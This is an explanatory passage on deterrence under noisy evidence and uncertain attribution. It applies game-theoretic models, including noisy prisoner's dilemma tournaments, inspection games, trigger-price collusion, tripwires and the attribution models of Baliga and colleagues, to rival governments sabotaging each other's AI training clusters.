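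In evolutionary simulations with memories of up to three rounds, Glynatsi and colleagues found that longer memory raised cooperation among strategies that tracked the order of moves, but had a negligible effect among those that only counted them. They argue that in noisy games, earlier rounds give a player context for judging the latest attack, and note that people often look back further than one round.

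*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) finds that frequent implementation errors progressively reduce the advantage that repeated play gives to cooperation, even when strategies have longer memory.

### Tournaments with noise

A strategy that repairs errors against a copy of itself may still do badly against other strategies. Bendor, Kramer and Stout tested this in a noisy computer tournament in 1991. Tit-for-tat performed rather poorly, and the effective strategies were generous, meaning that they cooperated more than their partners did. Kollock (1993) reached a similar view from simulations in which players could misperceive each other's contributions. According to *Cooperative Strategies in Low Noise Environments* (1996), he claimed that a forgiving strategy does better under such conditions than one that retaliates in kind.

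Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity, contrition and Pavlov under implementation errors, using tournaments, ecological simulation and theory. Their generous tit-for-tat, which forgave 10 percent of attacks, was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit-for-tat was even more effective against players that had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. They judged Pavlov not robust. They studied only errors in carrying out a choice, so their favourable results for contrition are little evidence of how it would perform under false alarms.

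In *Effects of Noise on Cooperation in Harsh Environments*, a bachelor's seminar paper, Gevers put the same strategies on a grid where players interacted with their neighbours, used up energy by living and died when they ran out. Harsher conditions favoured greater generosity, but contrite behaviour did best when mistakes or potential attackers were common. Gevers also reports that the most successful strategy in an earlier spatial model by Grim forgave 60 percent of attacks, well above the safe limit of 1/3. That limit assumes a rival looking for the best way to exploit A, so a higher rate can succeed in a population with few such rivals and still be reckless against a capable saboteur.

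Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament with a 1 percent chance that any intended move would flip. The average cooperation rate among the 63 original programs fell from 75 to 65 percent, and the rankings changed substantially. The winner cooperated 61 percent of the time, slightly less than average, while tit-for-tat cooperated 70 percent and finished below tenth place. A program by Otto Borufsen finished tenth. It plays much like tit-for-tat but has routines for escaping from alternating attacks and from mutual conflict. Every 25 moves, it also checks whether its opponent seems random or highly aggressive, and attacks if so.

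This result seems to conflict with the 1991 finding that effective strategies cooperated more than their partners, probably because the strategies faced different opponents. Many of Axelrod's entrants had written programs for play without errors, and some of those programs could be exploited once errors occurred. Knight and colleagues concede that judging the entries under noise is not entirely fair, because many entrants would probably have added forgiveness or error correction if the rules had included noise.

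According to Au and Nau, the noisy category of the 2005 Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma competition had 165 programs, the standard payoffs and a 10 percent chance that any move would misfire. Nobody misperceived a move, but players were not told when their own moves had misfired, so a contrite program lacked the information it needed.

| Rank | Program | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BWIN | 433.8 |
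| 2 | IMM01 | 414.1 |
| 3 | DBSz | 408.0 |
| 10 | lowESTFT_classic | 397.2 |
| 16 | TTFT | 393.4 |
| 25 | T4T | 390.0 |

Each entrant could submit up to 20 programs, and some used 19 of them to raise the score of the twentieth. The top two programs both had this kind of help. DBSz, one of nine versions of Au and Nau's Derived Belief Strategy, was the best program without such a team. All nine versions finished in the top 25, and Au and Nau calculated that DBSz would have won if teams had been limited to ten programs.

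The Derived Belief Strategy is designed to separate accidents from intentional attacks. It first learns rules about its opponent, such as "always cooperates after mutual cooperation". When a move breaks a rule that has held without exception, the program provisionally treats it as noise and plays as before while it monitors the next few rounds. If the odd behaviour continues, the program treats the opponent as having changed and revises its rules; otherwise, it classes the behaviour as an accident.

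Au and Nau took the idea from a British officer's First World War story. During an informal peace, a salvo landed while British and German soldiers were standing on their parapets, and a German climbed back up to apologise and blame the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau argue that the apology was believable because the German infantry had kept the peace until then.

Under this approach, if a suspicious failure occurred after years of peace, A would wait to see whether more failures followed. A would therefore respond more slowly if B really had turned hostile. Au and Nau consider it worth losing a few points to avoid mutual conflict, which was hard for their programs to recover from. That judgement suits a long game with small stakes. In a short AI race, one act of sabotage might decide the outcome before A had collected its evidence, and a patient saboteur might space its attacks widely enough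 to pass for noise.

### Repairs and their costs

The table below compares the strategies when both sides use the same one indefinitely, with the standard payoffs and a 1 percent error rate. Perception errors here include missed attacks and false alarms. The fourth column gives the lowest δ at which each strategy deters a rival that sees every move correctly.

| Strategy | Payoff with implementation errors | Payoff with perception errors | Lowest δ that deters | Main cost |
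|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.67 | Repairs neither error |
| Generous, q = 10% | 2.91 | 2.92 | 0.74 | Slower repair than at q = 1/3 |
| Generous, q = 1/3 | 2.97 | 2.98 | 1 | Any discounting makes attacks profitable |
| Contrite | 2.98 | 2.25 | 0.67 | Fails when the accused believes it is innocent |
| Pavlov | 2.95 | 2.95 | 1 | Weak against persistent attackers; fails when sides take turns |
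| Prudent Pavlov | 2.91 | 2.91 | 0.62 | Two rounds of mutual conflict after each error |

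## When retaliation deters despite false alarms

Tit-for-tat and its variants are fixed rules. A side that follows plain tit-for-tat retaliates after every alarm, even one it thinks is probably false. A real government would more likely weigh the chance that its rival is guilty, and the rival would take that into account when deciding whether to attack. Acemoglu and Wolitzky model this with a deterrence game in which B would like to attack and A wants to retaliate only if B has actually attacked.

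### One suspect, one round

B moves first and either leaves A's cluster alone or sabotages it. A then sees an alarm or no alarm, and either holds back or retaliates. An attack always sets off the alarm, but the alarm also goes off with probability π when B has done nothing. B is the only suspect, so A may doubt whether an attack took place but not who carried it out. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

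| Deterrence game | B keeps the peace | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 1, 1 | −l, x |
| A retaliates | g, −z | 0, 0 |

A has the payoffs of the assurance game, while B's resemble those of the prisoner's dilemma. B gets a payoff x greater than 1 from unpunished sabotage and loses z from undeserved retaliation. The examples below use l = 1, g = 0.5, x = 1.5 and z = 0.5.

This setup assumes that A prefers to retaliate against a guilty B, so A hesitates only because it doubts B's guilt. Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge that this assumption leaves out the central question of Cold War deterrence, which was whether the United States would really start a nuclear war over an attack on an ally.

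Without false alarms, A punishes every attack, so B gets 0 for attacking and 1 for keeping the peace, and deterrence is complete. False alarms make this outcome unstable. If B never attacked, every alarm would be false, so A would ignore alarms and B could attack without consequence. If A retaliated after every alarm, B would never attack, so every alarm would again be false and A would prefer not to retaliate. B can't attack every time either, because A would then always retaliate and B would do better to stop.

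In the only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing on its own, both sides randomize. B attacks with probability p\*, and A retaliates after an alarm with probability r\*. Each probability must leave the other side indifferent between its two moves, because a side that preferred one move would always choose it.

Let β be the probability, given an alarm, that B attacked. A expects (1 − β) − βl from holding back and (1 − β)g from retaliating. These are equal when β = (1 − g)/(1 − g + l), which is 1/3 in the example. With certain detection, Bayes' rule gives β = p/(p + (1 − p)π), and setting the two expressions for β equal gives

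p\* = π(1 − g)/(l + π(1 − g)).

B expects 1 − πr(1 + z) from keeping the peace, because a false alarm followed by retaliation turns its payoff of 1 into −z. It expects (1 − r)x from an attack. These are equal when

r\* = (x − 1)/(x − π(1 + z)).

The solution requires π(1 + z) to be below 1, so false alarms can't be too common.

| False-alarm rate (π) | B attacks (p\*) | A retaliates after an alarm (r\*) | Rounds with retaliation | Average payoff to A | Average payoff to B |
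|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 35% | 2.6% | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 9.1% | 42% | 11.4% | 0.82 | 0.88 |

Worse evidence leads to more attacks and more retaliation. When false alarms are more common, each alarm is weaker evidence of an attack, so B has to attack more often before A is willing to retaliate. A peaceful B also suffers more undeserved retaliation, which makes peace less attractive, so A has to answer a larger share of alarms to keep B from attacking every time. In both rows, two thirds of A's retaliation hits an innocent B, because A is willing to retaliate once the chance of guilt reaches one third.

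Acemoglu and Wolitzky classify this as an inspection game, a type of model developed in the 1960s for arms control and later applied to pollution and tax audits.

### Heavier penalties and sharper evidence

B's payoffs x and z appear only in the formula for r\*, and A's payoffs g and l only in the formula for p\*. Suppose A finds a form of retaliation that lowers B's payoff by one more point, whether or not B is guilty, without changing A's payoffs. A then retaliates after 21 percent of alarms instead of 35 percent, and B attacks as often as before. The heavier penalty keeps B indifferent even though A retaliates less often, but it doesn't change how much suspicion A needs before it will retaliate.

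Tsebelis (1989) used the same reasoning to challenge the idea that higher fines reduce crime. If the police enforce the law only when crime is common enough to justify the effort, a higher fine leads them to enforce it less and leaves the crime rate unchanged. A heavier penalty can even increase attacks if it makes A's mistakes worse for A. If g falls from 0.5 to 0 because A more strongly regrets punishing an innocent B, p\* rises from 2.4 to 4.8 percent.

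Acemoglu and Wolitzky call the result for fines extreme, because it requires the enforcer to react abruptly. In the simple game, A never retaliates if the attack rate is slightly below p\* and always does if it is slightly above. If A's willingness to retaliate grows gradually with its suspicion, a heavier penalty reduces both attacks and retaliation. For example, if l is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 and only A knows its value, the penalty described above lowers the attack rate from 2.1 to 1.9 percent. Heavier penalties therefore deter some attacks in this version, but they mainly reduce how often A retaliates.

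Better evidence can also backfire, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain using a result from Baliga and colleagues. Suppose A buys a forensic tool that finds proof of sabotage in a fifth of real attacks and never produces false proof. An alarm without proof is now weaker evidence of an attack than an alarm was before. If A retaliated only when it had proof, B would escape punishment four times out of five and gain by attacking. B therefore attacks more often, until A is again willing to retaliate after an unproven alarm. At π = 5 percent, the attack rate rises from 2.4 to 3.0 percent, and A is slightly worse off than without the tool.

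A much better tool has the opposite effect. If it found proof in half of all attacks, B would expect only 0.75 from an attack and 1 from peace, even if A ignored every unproven alarm. B would stop attacking, and A would no longer retaliate against an innocent B. With these payoffs, the tool has to find proof in more than a third of attacks to deter B when A ignores unproven alarms.

A could also stop the attacks with its original evidence if it could commit in advance to retaliating after slightly more than 35 percent of alarms. B would then never attack, and A's average payoff would rise from 0.95 to 0.99. But A would know after every alarm that B was innocent, so in a single round it would have no reason to keep its commitment to retaliate.

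### Punishment for a fixed time

Repeated interaction can provide the reason. Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) shows how this works in a cartel, a group of firms that restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm can secretly produce more than its share. The others see only the market price, which falls both when a firm overproduces and when demand is weak. In the model, the firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods, then restrict output again.

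No firm ever cheats in this equilibrium. Each firm knows the others have no reason to cheat, so they all know that a low price reflects weak demand, and they fight a price war anyway. If they didn't, cheating would become profitable and the arrangement would collapse. A firm can't gain by sitting out the price war alone, because ordinary competition is its best response when its rivals are competing.

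To apply this to A and B, suppose both governments see the same alarm. It goes off with probability π if nobody attacked and φ if somebody did. (φ is the detection rate, written d in the earlier formula for alarms.) After an alarm, A and B sabotage each other for L rounds and then return to peace. A round of peace is worth v to each side and a round of conflict is worth 0.

Let V be the value of the relationship to each side at the start of a peaceful round. The next round is also peaceful unless a false alarm goes off, in which case the sides wait L rounds for peace to return. So

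V = v + δ[(1 − π)V + πδᴸV],

which gives

V = v/(1 − δ + δπ(1 − δᴸ)).

An act of sabotage raises the probability of an alarm from π to φ. An alarm postpones peace by L rounds and so costs each side (1 − δᴸ)V, beginning in the next round. Sabotage therefore doesn't pay as long as

immediate gain from sabotage ≤ δ(φ − π)(1 − δᴸ)V.

With v = 1, δ = 0.95, π = 5 percent, φ = 60 percent and L = 5, V is about 16.5, compared with 20 if there were no false alarms. The threat deters any sabotage that gains less than about 1.9, roughly the value of two peaceful rounds. Peace lasts 20 rounds on average before a false alarm interrupts it for five, so the two sides spend a fifth of their time punishing attacks that never happened. In general, Green and Porter's formula gives the share of time spent at peace as 1/(1 + πL).

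| Length of punishment (L) | Largest gain deterred | Long-run share of time in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.5 | 5% |
| 5 rounds | 1.9 | 20% |
| 10 rounds | 3.0 | 33% |
| 20 rounds | 4.2 | 50% |
| Permanent | 5.4 | 100% |

Longer punishments can deter attacks that offer larger gains, but each added round adds less deterrence than the one before. False alarms also trigger these punishments, which lowers V and leaves B with less to lose. In the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, peace is worth 2 more per round than mutual conflict, and attacking a peaceful rival gains 2, so three rounds of punishment are enough to deter an attack.

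Retaliation can deter only small gains when the evidence is poor or the rivalry will probably end soon. With a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, even permanent punishment deters only gains up to 1.6. If the false-alarm rate stays at 5 percent but δ falls to 0.7, which corresponds to about three rounds left, the limit is about 1.1. A sabotage operation that could decide an AI race would probably be worth more than that.

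Both sides lose from any alarm under this scheme, so neither gains from a false one, whereas contrite tit-for-tat gave A a reason to tamper with a shared monitoring body. A saboteur would still want to suppress a true alarm. The disadvantage is that an innocent victim is punished along with the attacker. Green and Porter deliberately built this restriction into their model, in which firms cannot punish a suspected cheat alone.

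Green and Porter thought the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s fitted their assumptions well. In their numerical example, prices fall below the trigger in 2.5 percent of normal weeks and each price war lasts ten weeks, which they note is roughly what Porter estimated for the railways. Such an industry has about one price war a year and spends a fifth of its time fighting them. The price wars hold the cartel together, though an outside observer might see them as repeated failures. Likewise, when a truce between two states regularly breaks down and always resumes, the breakdowns may be what sustains it.

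People may be less willing to return to peace than the theory requires. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* tested this model and a rival one in the laboratory and found support for both, but it also reports that permanent price wars described the players' behaviour better than temporary ones. If A and B behaved like that, the first false alarm, which comes after 20 rounds on average in the example, would end their peace for good.

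### Choosing which alarms to punish

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) worked out the most efficient version of such a scheme. The blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) quotes Pearce's explanation that milder punishment after a wider range of signals generally wastes value, because the wider range is worse at separating good behaviour from bad. The players should instead punish only after the most incriminating signals, and as harshly as they can. After each cooperative round they either start again or begin the worst equilibrium available.

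Suppose A and B agree to ignore ordinary alarms and react only to very strong evidence, which turns up in 30 percent of real attacks and in 0.5 percent of peaceful rounds. Because they now miss most attacks, they need nine rounds of punishment to deter a gain of 1.9. But false alarms are so rare that conflict takes up only about 4 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent before. Unlike generous tit-for-tat, which forgives at random, this rule ignores alarms based on the strength of the evidence. However, each mistaken conflict lasts nearly twice as long, which is a serious drawback if a long conflict might escalate.

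Two rivals would have to settle the threshold and the length of punishment. Green and Porter accept that such an arrangement could arise tacitly, but they think an explicit agreement is more natural because the required conduct is complex and needs close coordination. States face a similar choice in arms control. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) compares unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation as ways to reduce the intensity of an arms race. It considers them under imperfect intelligence and problems of interpretation, and when a state deliberately misrepresents itself. Negotiation could settle the details of a punishment scheme, but a government that expected to cheat would have a reason to bargain for a high threshold.

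### Tripwires

Sabotage also comes in degrees. B might slow a training run slightly or destroy the whole cluster, and A might misjudge how much of the damage B caused. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2023) models this kind of situation as a dispute over a pie of size 1. B takes a share, A sees a noisy measurement of it, and A then either accepts the loss or starts a conflict that leaves both with nothing. B can take more than the whole pie, in which case accepting the loss leaves A worse off than a conflict would.

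If they play once, B takes exactly the whole pie in any equilibrium in which A sometimes accepts. A is indifferent between accepting and fighting, and in the equilibrium with the least conflict it fights when the reading exceeds a threshold. Both sides would be better off if B took a little less and A accepted. But A can't see a small concession clearly, so the concession lowers the risk of conflict by too little to make up for what B gives up. In Wolitzky's example with normally distributed noise, A accepts 70 percent of the time when the variance of the noise is 0.5 and 38 percent when it is 1.

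If the game repeats, A can use a tripwire, a boundary that A has to defend whenever B appears to cross it. Schelling (1966) argued that the United States had to defend California, for example, because if it let the Soviets have California, they would no longer believe that it would fight for Oregon or Florida.

In Wolitzky's tripwire, B takes a moderate share of the pie, and A accepts every reading up to a threshold and rejects every reading above it. A rejection leads to permanent conflict with some probability, and this risk keeps B from taking more. If A accepts a reading above the threshold, permanent conflict is certain, which keeps A from letting a violation pass. The arrangement can support any division of the pie with little risk of conflict if very high readings are strong evidence of a larger claim, both sides are patient, and both see the readings.

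The last condition is essential because if only A sees the readings, B can't tell when A has let a violation pass. A also knows that in this arrangement B takes only its moderate share, so a high reading must be noise and A would rather accept it. But if A accepts everything, B has no reason to be moderate. Wolitzky proves that with private readings, B takes the whole pie whenever there is any chance that A will accept. The proof covers only strategies that depend on the history both sides can see and on A's latest reading. It is not known whether more complicated strategies could restore deterrence, but Wolitzky suspects they would be unrealistic.

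Wolitzky concludes that a government can deter better by committing to publicise its evidence, and notes that firms and governments often hide the fact that they have been hacked. If A hides a breach, it avoids the awkward question of how to respond, but B can then assume that A won't respond to the next one.

Wolitzky shows that even with public tripwires, the probability that the two sides are in conflict approaches 1 over time if a rejected claim leads to a conflict that can never end. The risk has to persist because, if it ever became negligible, B could take as much as it liked from then on. If the rivals are patient and have good evidence, the expected time before conflict can still be very long, so their payoffs can be close to those of lasting peace.

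## When the attacker may be misidentified

Until now A has had only one suspect, so it has doubted only whether an attack took place. If a third state, E, could also have sabotaged the cluster, A may be certain of the attack and still punish the wrong state. Baliga and colleagues model this situation with one defender and any number of suspects. Their main finding is that when one suspect becomes more aggressive, all the others can attack more safely.

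### Who moves and what A sees

In each round, with probability γ, one of the n suspects, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. A doesn't observe this decision. It sees a signal s and then retaliates against one suspect, several or none. The signal has probability πᵢ(s) if suspect i attacked and π₀(s) if nobody did.

Retaliation lowers a suspect's payoff by 1. Suspect i gains xᵢ from an attack. Only i knows xᵢ, which varies from one opportunity to the next. A gets yᵢ from punishing i if i is guilty, and yᵢ − 1 if i is innocent. An attack always lowers A's payoff by more than A can recover by punishing the culprit.

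A works out each suspect's guilt with Bayes' rule. If aᵢ is the probability that suspect i attacks in a given round, the probability that i is guilty after signal s is

βᵢ(s) = aᵢπᵢ(s) / (Σⱼ aⱼπⱼ(s) + (1 − Σⱼ aⱼ)π₀(s)).

The numerator is the probability that i attacks and produces s. The denominator adds up every way in which s can arise, including a false alarm. A then retaliates against i if

yᵢ > 1 − βᵢ(s),

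which means that the value of punishing a guilty i exceeds the probability that i is innocent. If yᵢ is 0.5, A needs to be more than 50 percent sure.

Suspect i, in turn, attacks if

xᵢ > Σₛ (πᵢ(s) − π₀(s)) rᵢ(s),

where rᵢ(s) is the probability that A retaliates against i after signal s. The right-hand side is the risk of retaliation that i adds by attacking. A suspect that A would punish anyway adds little risk by attacking, so the threat barely deters it.

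### How one state's aggression emboldens another

Suppose an attack by B leaves evidence pointing to B with probability 0.6, leaves evidence pointing to E with probability 0.3, and otherwise goes unnoticed. For an attack by E, the first two probabilities are swapped. There are no false alarms, and A punishes a suspect that is more than 50 percent likely to be guilty. The table shows what happens when A finds evidence pointing to B.

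| E's attacks for each attack by B | Probability that B is guilty | A's response | Risk that B adds by attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | Punishes B | 60% |
| 2 | 50% | Indifferent between B, E and neither | 0 to 60% |
| 3 | 40% | Punishes E | 0% |

In the first row, the probability that B is guilty is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3). In the last, it is 0.6/(0.6 + 3 × 0.3), because E's attacks now produce most of the evidence that points to B. B's methods and A's forensic tools are the same in both rows, but B attacks only for a gain above 0.6 in the first row and for any gain in the last.

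B's extra attacks make it more suspect again, which limits the effect. If E keeps attacking at its new rate and B has enough opportunities worth taking, B attacks more until its rate is half of E's, up from a third. This also helps E, because the probability that E is guilty given the same evidence falls from 60 to 50 percent. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), for example, Baliga says that if the United States suspected Russia of every intrusion, China or even France could hack it with little fear of punishment.

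E's aggression could also lead A to punish B more often overall, since some of E's additional attacks leave evidence against B. But B can't avoid that punishment by staying peaceful, so it doesn't deter B from attacking.

In some economic models of crime waves, more crime overwhelms the police and so encourages still more crime. These models can have several equilibria, some with much more crime than others. Baliga and colleagues prove that their model has only one equilibrium, because suspicion depends on how often the suspects attack relative to each other. If B and E both doubled their attacks, each would be at least as suspect as before.

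The model also implies that A can't safely ignore less aggressive suspects. If A blamed every attack on the most aggressive state, the others could attack without being punished. Baliga and colleagues therefore criticise the 2018 US strategy of concentrating on China and Russia. They think it would encourage other attackers, which would in turn make China and Russia less suspect when an attack occurs.

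### When better evidence helps

A change in A's evidence improves deterrence if, at the suspects' current rates of attack, attacking would raise each suspect's risk of retaliation by more than it did before the change. Baliga and colleagues use this rule to identify which improvements in attribution improve deterrence.

| Change in A's evidence | Attacks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Fall | Each alarm is stronger evidence of guilt, and an attack adds more to the attacker's risk |
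| A detects more attacks and can always tell who made them | Fall | The culprits face more retaliation, and no other suspect escapes it |
| A detects more attacks and identifies culprits as well as before | Fall | Guilt becomes more likely after every alarm, as it does with fewer false alarms |
| A stops noticing attacks that it could never pin on the culprit | Fall | The remaining evidence points more clearly to the other suspects |
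| A detects more attacks but confuses their source with another suspect | Can rise | The new cases weaken the evidence against that other suspect |
| A finds proof in some attacks that it would have punished anyway | Can rise | An alarm without proof becomes weaker evidence |

The last row is the forensic tool from the one-suspect game, which backfired when it found proof too rarely. Baliga and colleagues illustrate the second row with Stuxnet, the worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges without being noticed. If Stuxnet had contained a feature found only in American attacks, Iran would have gained by learning to detect that feature. The United States would have faced more retaliation, and Iran would have been no more likely to punish anyone else by mistake.

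In the fourth row, surprisingly, A gains by noticing less. In the 1998 Solar Sunrise investigation, for example, US investigators blamed Iraq for intrusions by three teenagers. After such a mistake, the United States might hesitate to respond to a real Iraqi attack that looked similar. If its monitors had been unable to detect intrusions by independent hackers, the same evidence would have pointed more clearly to Iraq. Noticing less helps only if the United States wouldn't have retaliated against the hackers anyway, and this leaves aside the value of detecting an intrusion to repair the damage.

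Baliga and colleagues show how detection can backfire with a hypothetical example in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. At first, it fails to detect a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest leave evidence that points to Israel. Saudi attacks are equally likely to go undetected, to look Israeli or to be clearly Saudi. Israel takes 80 percent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50 percent. Evidence pointing to Israel is therefore correct 76 percent of the time, just enough for Iran to retaliate, while evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia is always correct.

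Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks that it used to miss, but these attacks look Saudi. At the old rates of attack, evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia is now correct only 38 percent of the time, so Iran stops acting on it. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. Since some of those attacks look Israeli, evidence pointing to Israel is now correct only 62 percent of the time, and Iran stops acting on that too. Israel then also attacks at every opportunity, so Iran deters neither country even though it detects every Israeli attack.

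These results assume that suspects know how good the defender's evidence is. A defender that improved its evidence in complete secrecy could only gain. Baliga and colleagues consider this less realistic and expect the same effects if suspects have a rough idea of the defender's abilities.

### False flags

In a false-flag operation, an attacker makes its attack look like the work of someone else. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses to attack the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang with malware that became known as Olympic Destroyer. North Korea was a plausible culprit because it had earlier hacked Sony Pictures. The US National Security Agency reported that Russian hackers had used Iranian tools against organisations in the Middle East. In 2016, someone calling himself Guccifer 2.0, supposedly a lone Romanian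 hacker, claimed to have hacked the Democratic National Committee. US authorities determined that Russian security agencies had carried out the hack and were using the name to hide their role.

Baliga and colleagues ask whom an attacker would choose to imitate. They find that, other things equal, it prefers a state that is more aggressive, easier to imitate, and easier to detect and identify. An attacker can hide better behind an easily identified state because a larger share of the attacks with that state's traces are the state's own. Suppose that E can copy B's tools perfectly and that B attacks five times as often as E. If all of B's attacks leave traces of its tools, E is responsible for only one in six of the attacks with those traces. If only a fifth of B's attacks leave them, E is responsible for half. The disguise loses value as E uses it more, because the traces become more likely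 to indicate E.

False flags also help a real attacker deny responsibility. In the intrusions known as Titan Rain, hackers stole US Army helicopter specifications and the Air Force's flight-planning software, among other data. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but independent Chinese hackers or another state could have been responsible, and the United States didn't retaliate. Baliga and colleagues think fear of a false flag was a key reason for American restraint in such cases. We can't tell from known cases how often false flags succeed, because the false flags that investigators know about are mostly ones that failed.

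### Committing in advance

A may deter more attacks if it decides how to respond before they happen, for example through a published doctrine or by giving military commanders standing orders. Baliga and colleagues prove that the best such commitment never leads any suspect to attack more often than it would without one. One of their examples shows that the commitment needn't make A's response harsher after every kind of evidence. In it, a single suspect has an opportunity to attack in half of all rounds, and A sees one of three signals.

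| Signal | Probability if nobody attacked | Probability if the suspect attacked | Retaliation without commitment | Retaliation with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 1/2 | 1/6 | Never | Never |
| Ambiguous evidence | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50% | Never |
| Strong evidence | 1/6 | 1/2 | 50% | 75% |

Without commitment, the suspect attacks whenever it can. With commitment, it attacks in a quarter of all rounds, and A retaliates in 19 percent of rounds instead of 33 percent. Ambiguous evidence is equally likely whether or not the suspect attacked, so retaliating after it does not make attacking riskier for the suspect. Once the threat of retaliation after strong evidence deters half of the attacks, the probability that the suspect is guilty when the evidence is ambiguous also falls, from 50 to 25 percent.

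Baliga and colleagues therefore disagree with calls for harsher retaliation across the board, such as Clarke and Knake's (2010) proposal to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack launched from their territory. A server's location is weak evidence of who attacked, and acting on it in the Solar Sunrise case would have meant punishing Abu Dhabi. They also advise a defender to direct its extra threats at the suspects it can most easily deter, rather than the most aggressive ones. The most easily deterred suspects are those whose attacks are easy to attribute, or who would change their behaviour in response to a slightly higher risk.

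In the model, deterrence always improves when A gains a weapon that does more damage than any it already has. Gaining a milder weapon can weaken deterrence, because A may be tempted to use it instead of a stronger one when unsure who attacked, and suspects will anticipate this. But the only downside of hitting an innocent state in the model is a fixed loss to A, which leaves out much of the danger of heavy retaliation.

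### Accusations and claims of strength

A may know who attacked it and still say nothing. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, give the example of Syria, which didn't immediately acknowledge Israel's destruction of a nuclear facility it was building, let alone blame Israel. In their model, an attacker is either vulnerable to blame or not. Blame can take the form of a counterattack or simply public exposure. A victim that can't tell which type it faces should blame the attacker if the probability that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds

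(cost of failed blame − cost of silence) / (gain from effective blame + cost of failed blame).

If the victim's payoff is −4 for failed blame, −1 for silence and 2 for effective blame, blame is better than silence only when it has more than a 50 percent chance of being effective. If public anger lowers the payoff for silence to −3, that threshold falls to about 17 percent. Political pressure can therefore lead a government to make an accusation on much weaker grounds.

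An attacker that isn't vulnerable always attacks, however good the victim's evidence. Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely gains by improving its attribution, and that it can deter attacks only by making them less rewarding or making blame more painful. Baliga and colleagues are more optimistic about better evidence, partly because they assume that retaliation always hurts. Edwards and colleagues' threshold uses the victim's belief from before the attack. But if vulnerable attackers sometimes hold back and the others never do, an attack is evidence that the attacker isn't vulnerable, and the victim should be more cautious than the threshold suggests.

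A might instead try to deter attacks by advertising its strength. In cyber conflict it can't easily prove such a claim, because demonstrating a weapon reveals the software flaw that the weapon relies on. In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) ask whether unproven claims can help a defender facing a single attacker. They find that such claims can deter the attacker in some cases and lure it into attacking more in others, and that the defender can gain either way.

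The working version, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt's *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019), explains how. In equilibrium, a defender can't always tell the truth about its strength, because some defenders would gain by lying if the attacker believed every claim. Claims can still carry some information. In one equilibrium, strong defenders always claim to be strong and weak ones sometimes do. After claiming strength, the defender retaliates whatever its monitors report. Because holding back then doesn't protect the attacker, it attacks more often than it does after an admission of weakness. The defender can benefit because fewer of its reprisals hit an innocent party and more of the attacks come when it is strong. This result requires correct retaliation to bring the defender a substantial benefit, such as stopping an attack in progress. Retaliating after A's training run was already lost would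 bring much less.

### Suspects that A doesn't know about

All these models assume that A has a complete list of suspects. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) drops this assumption, but to answer a different question: whether an agent that has located another should strike it, cooperate with it or do neither. The choice that is best when no unknown agent acts remains best, whatever else the agent believes about unknown agents, only if the probability that one acts is below a threshold. Without further assumptions, this threshold is always under one half, and it is 44.5 percent in an example with a known aggressor and three time steps. Above the threshold, some belief about the unknown agents would make a different choice better, though A may have no reason to hold that belief.

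Dam doesn't model attribution, so the paper adds little on whom A should blame, but it gives A a reason to consider who else might see and respond to its retaliation. The effect of unknown suspects on blame follows more directly from the formula for guilt. Suppose an unidentified group attacks as often as B and E do, and its attacks point to B with probability 0.3. The probability that B is guilty when the evidence points to it falls from 67 to 50 percent, and A is no longer sure enough to punish B. An unknown attacker therefore protects B from punishment as a more aggressive E would, and A can't threaten that attacker because it doesn't know the attacker exists.

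### When the innocent strike back

Baliga and colleagues' model ends after A retaliates, so a state that A has wrongly punished never responds. Suppose instead that it strikes back and does damage k to A, while a guilty state accepts its punishment. A mistake now costs A 1 + k, and A needs a probability of guilt above

1 − y/(1 + k).

With y = 0.5 and k = 1, A must be 75 percent sure of a suspect's guilt before retaliating, up from 50 percent. In the example where B and E attack equally often, A can never be more than 67 percent sure, so it stops retaliating against either. If B and E have the same opportunities and gains, both then attack whenever an attack is worth anything to them. B's readiness to avenge a wrongful punishment protects it even when it is guilty, because A can't tell whether it is. If guilty states also strike back, A has even less reason to retaliate.

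If A doesn't anticipate that a wrongly accused state will strike back, it retaliates too readily. Suppose B and E each attack ten times. A notices 18 of the 20 attacks and blames the wrong state for six of them. Each time A retaliates against the wrong state, that state sees an unprovoked attack and strikes back, and A counts this as a second attack by the same state. If both follow tit-for-tat, they fall into the same echo that follows a false alarm, while the real attacker stays out of it.

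If E is also in the AI race, it may gain from a conflict between A and B. It then has a reason to imitate B even if A would never punish E. The model leaves out this motive because no suspect's payoff depends on what happens to another suspect. Baliga warns in Kellogg Insight that someone who wanted a war between the United States and China could stage an attack that appeared to come from China.

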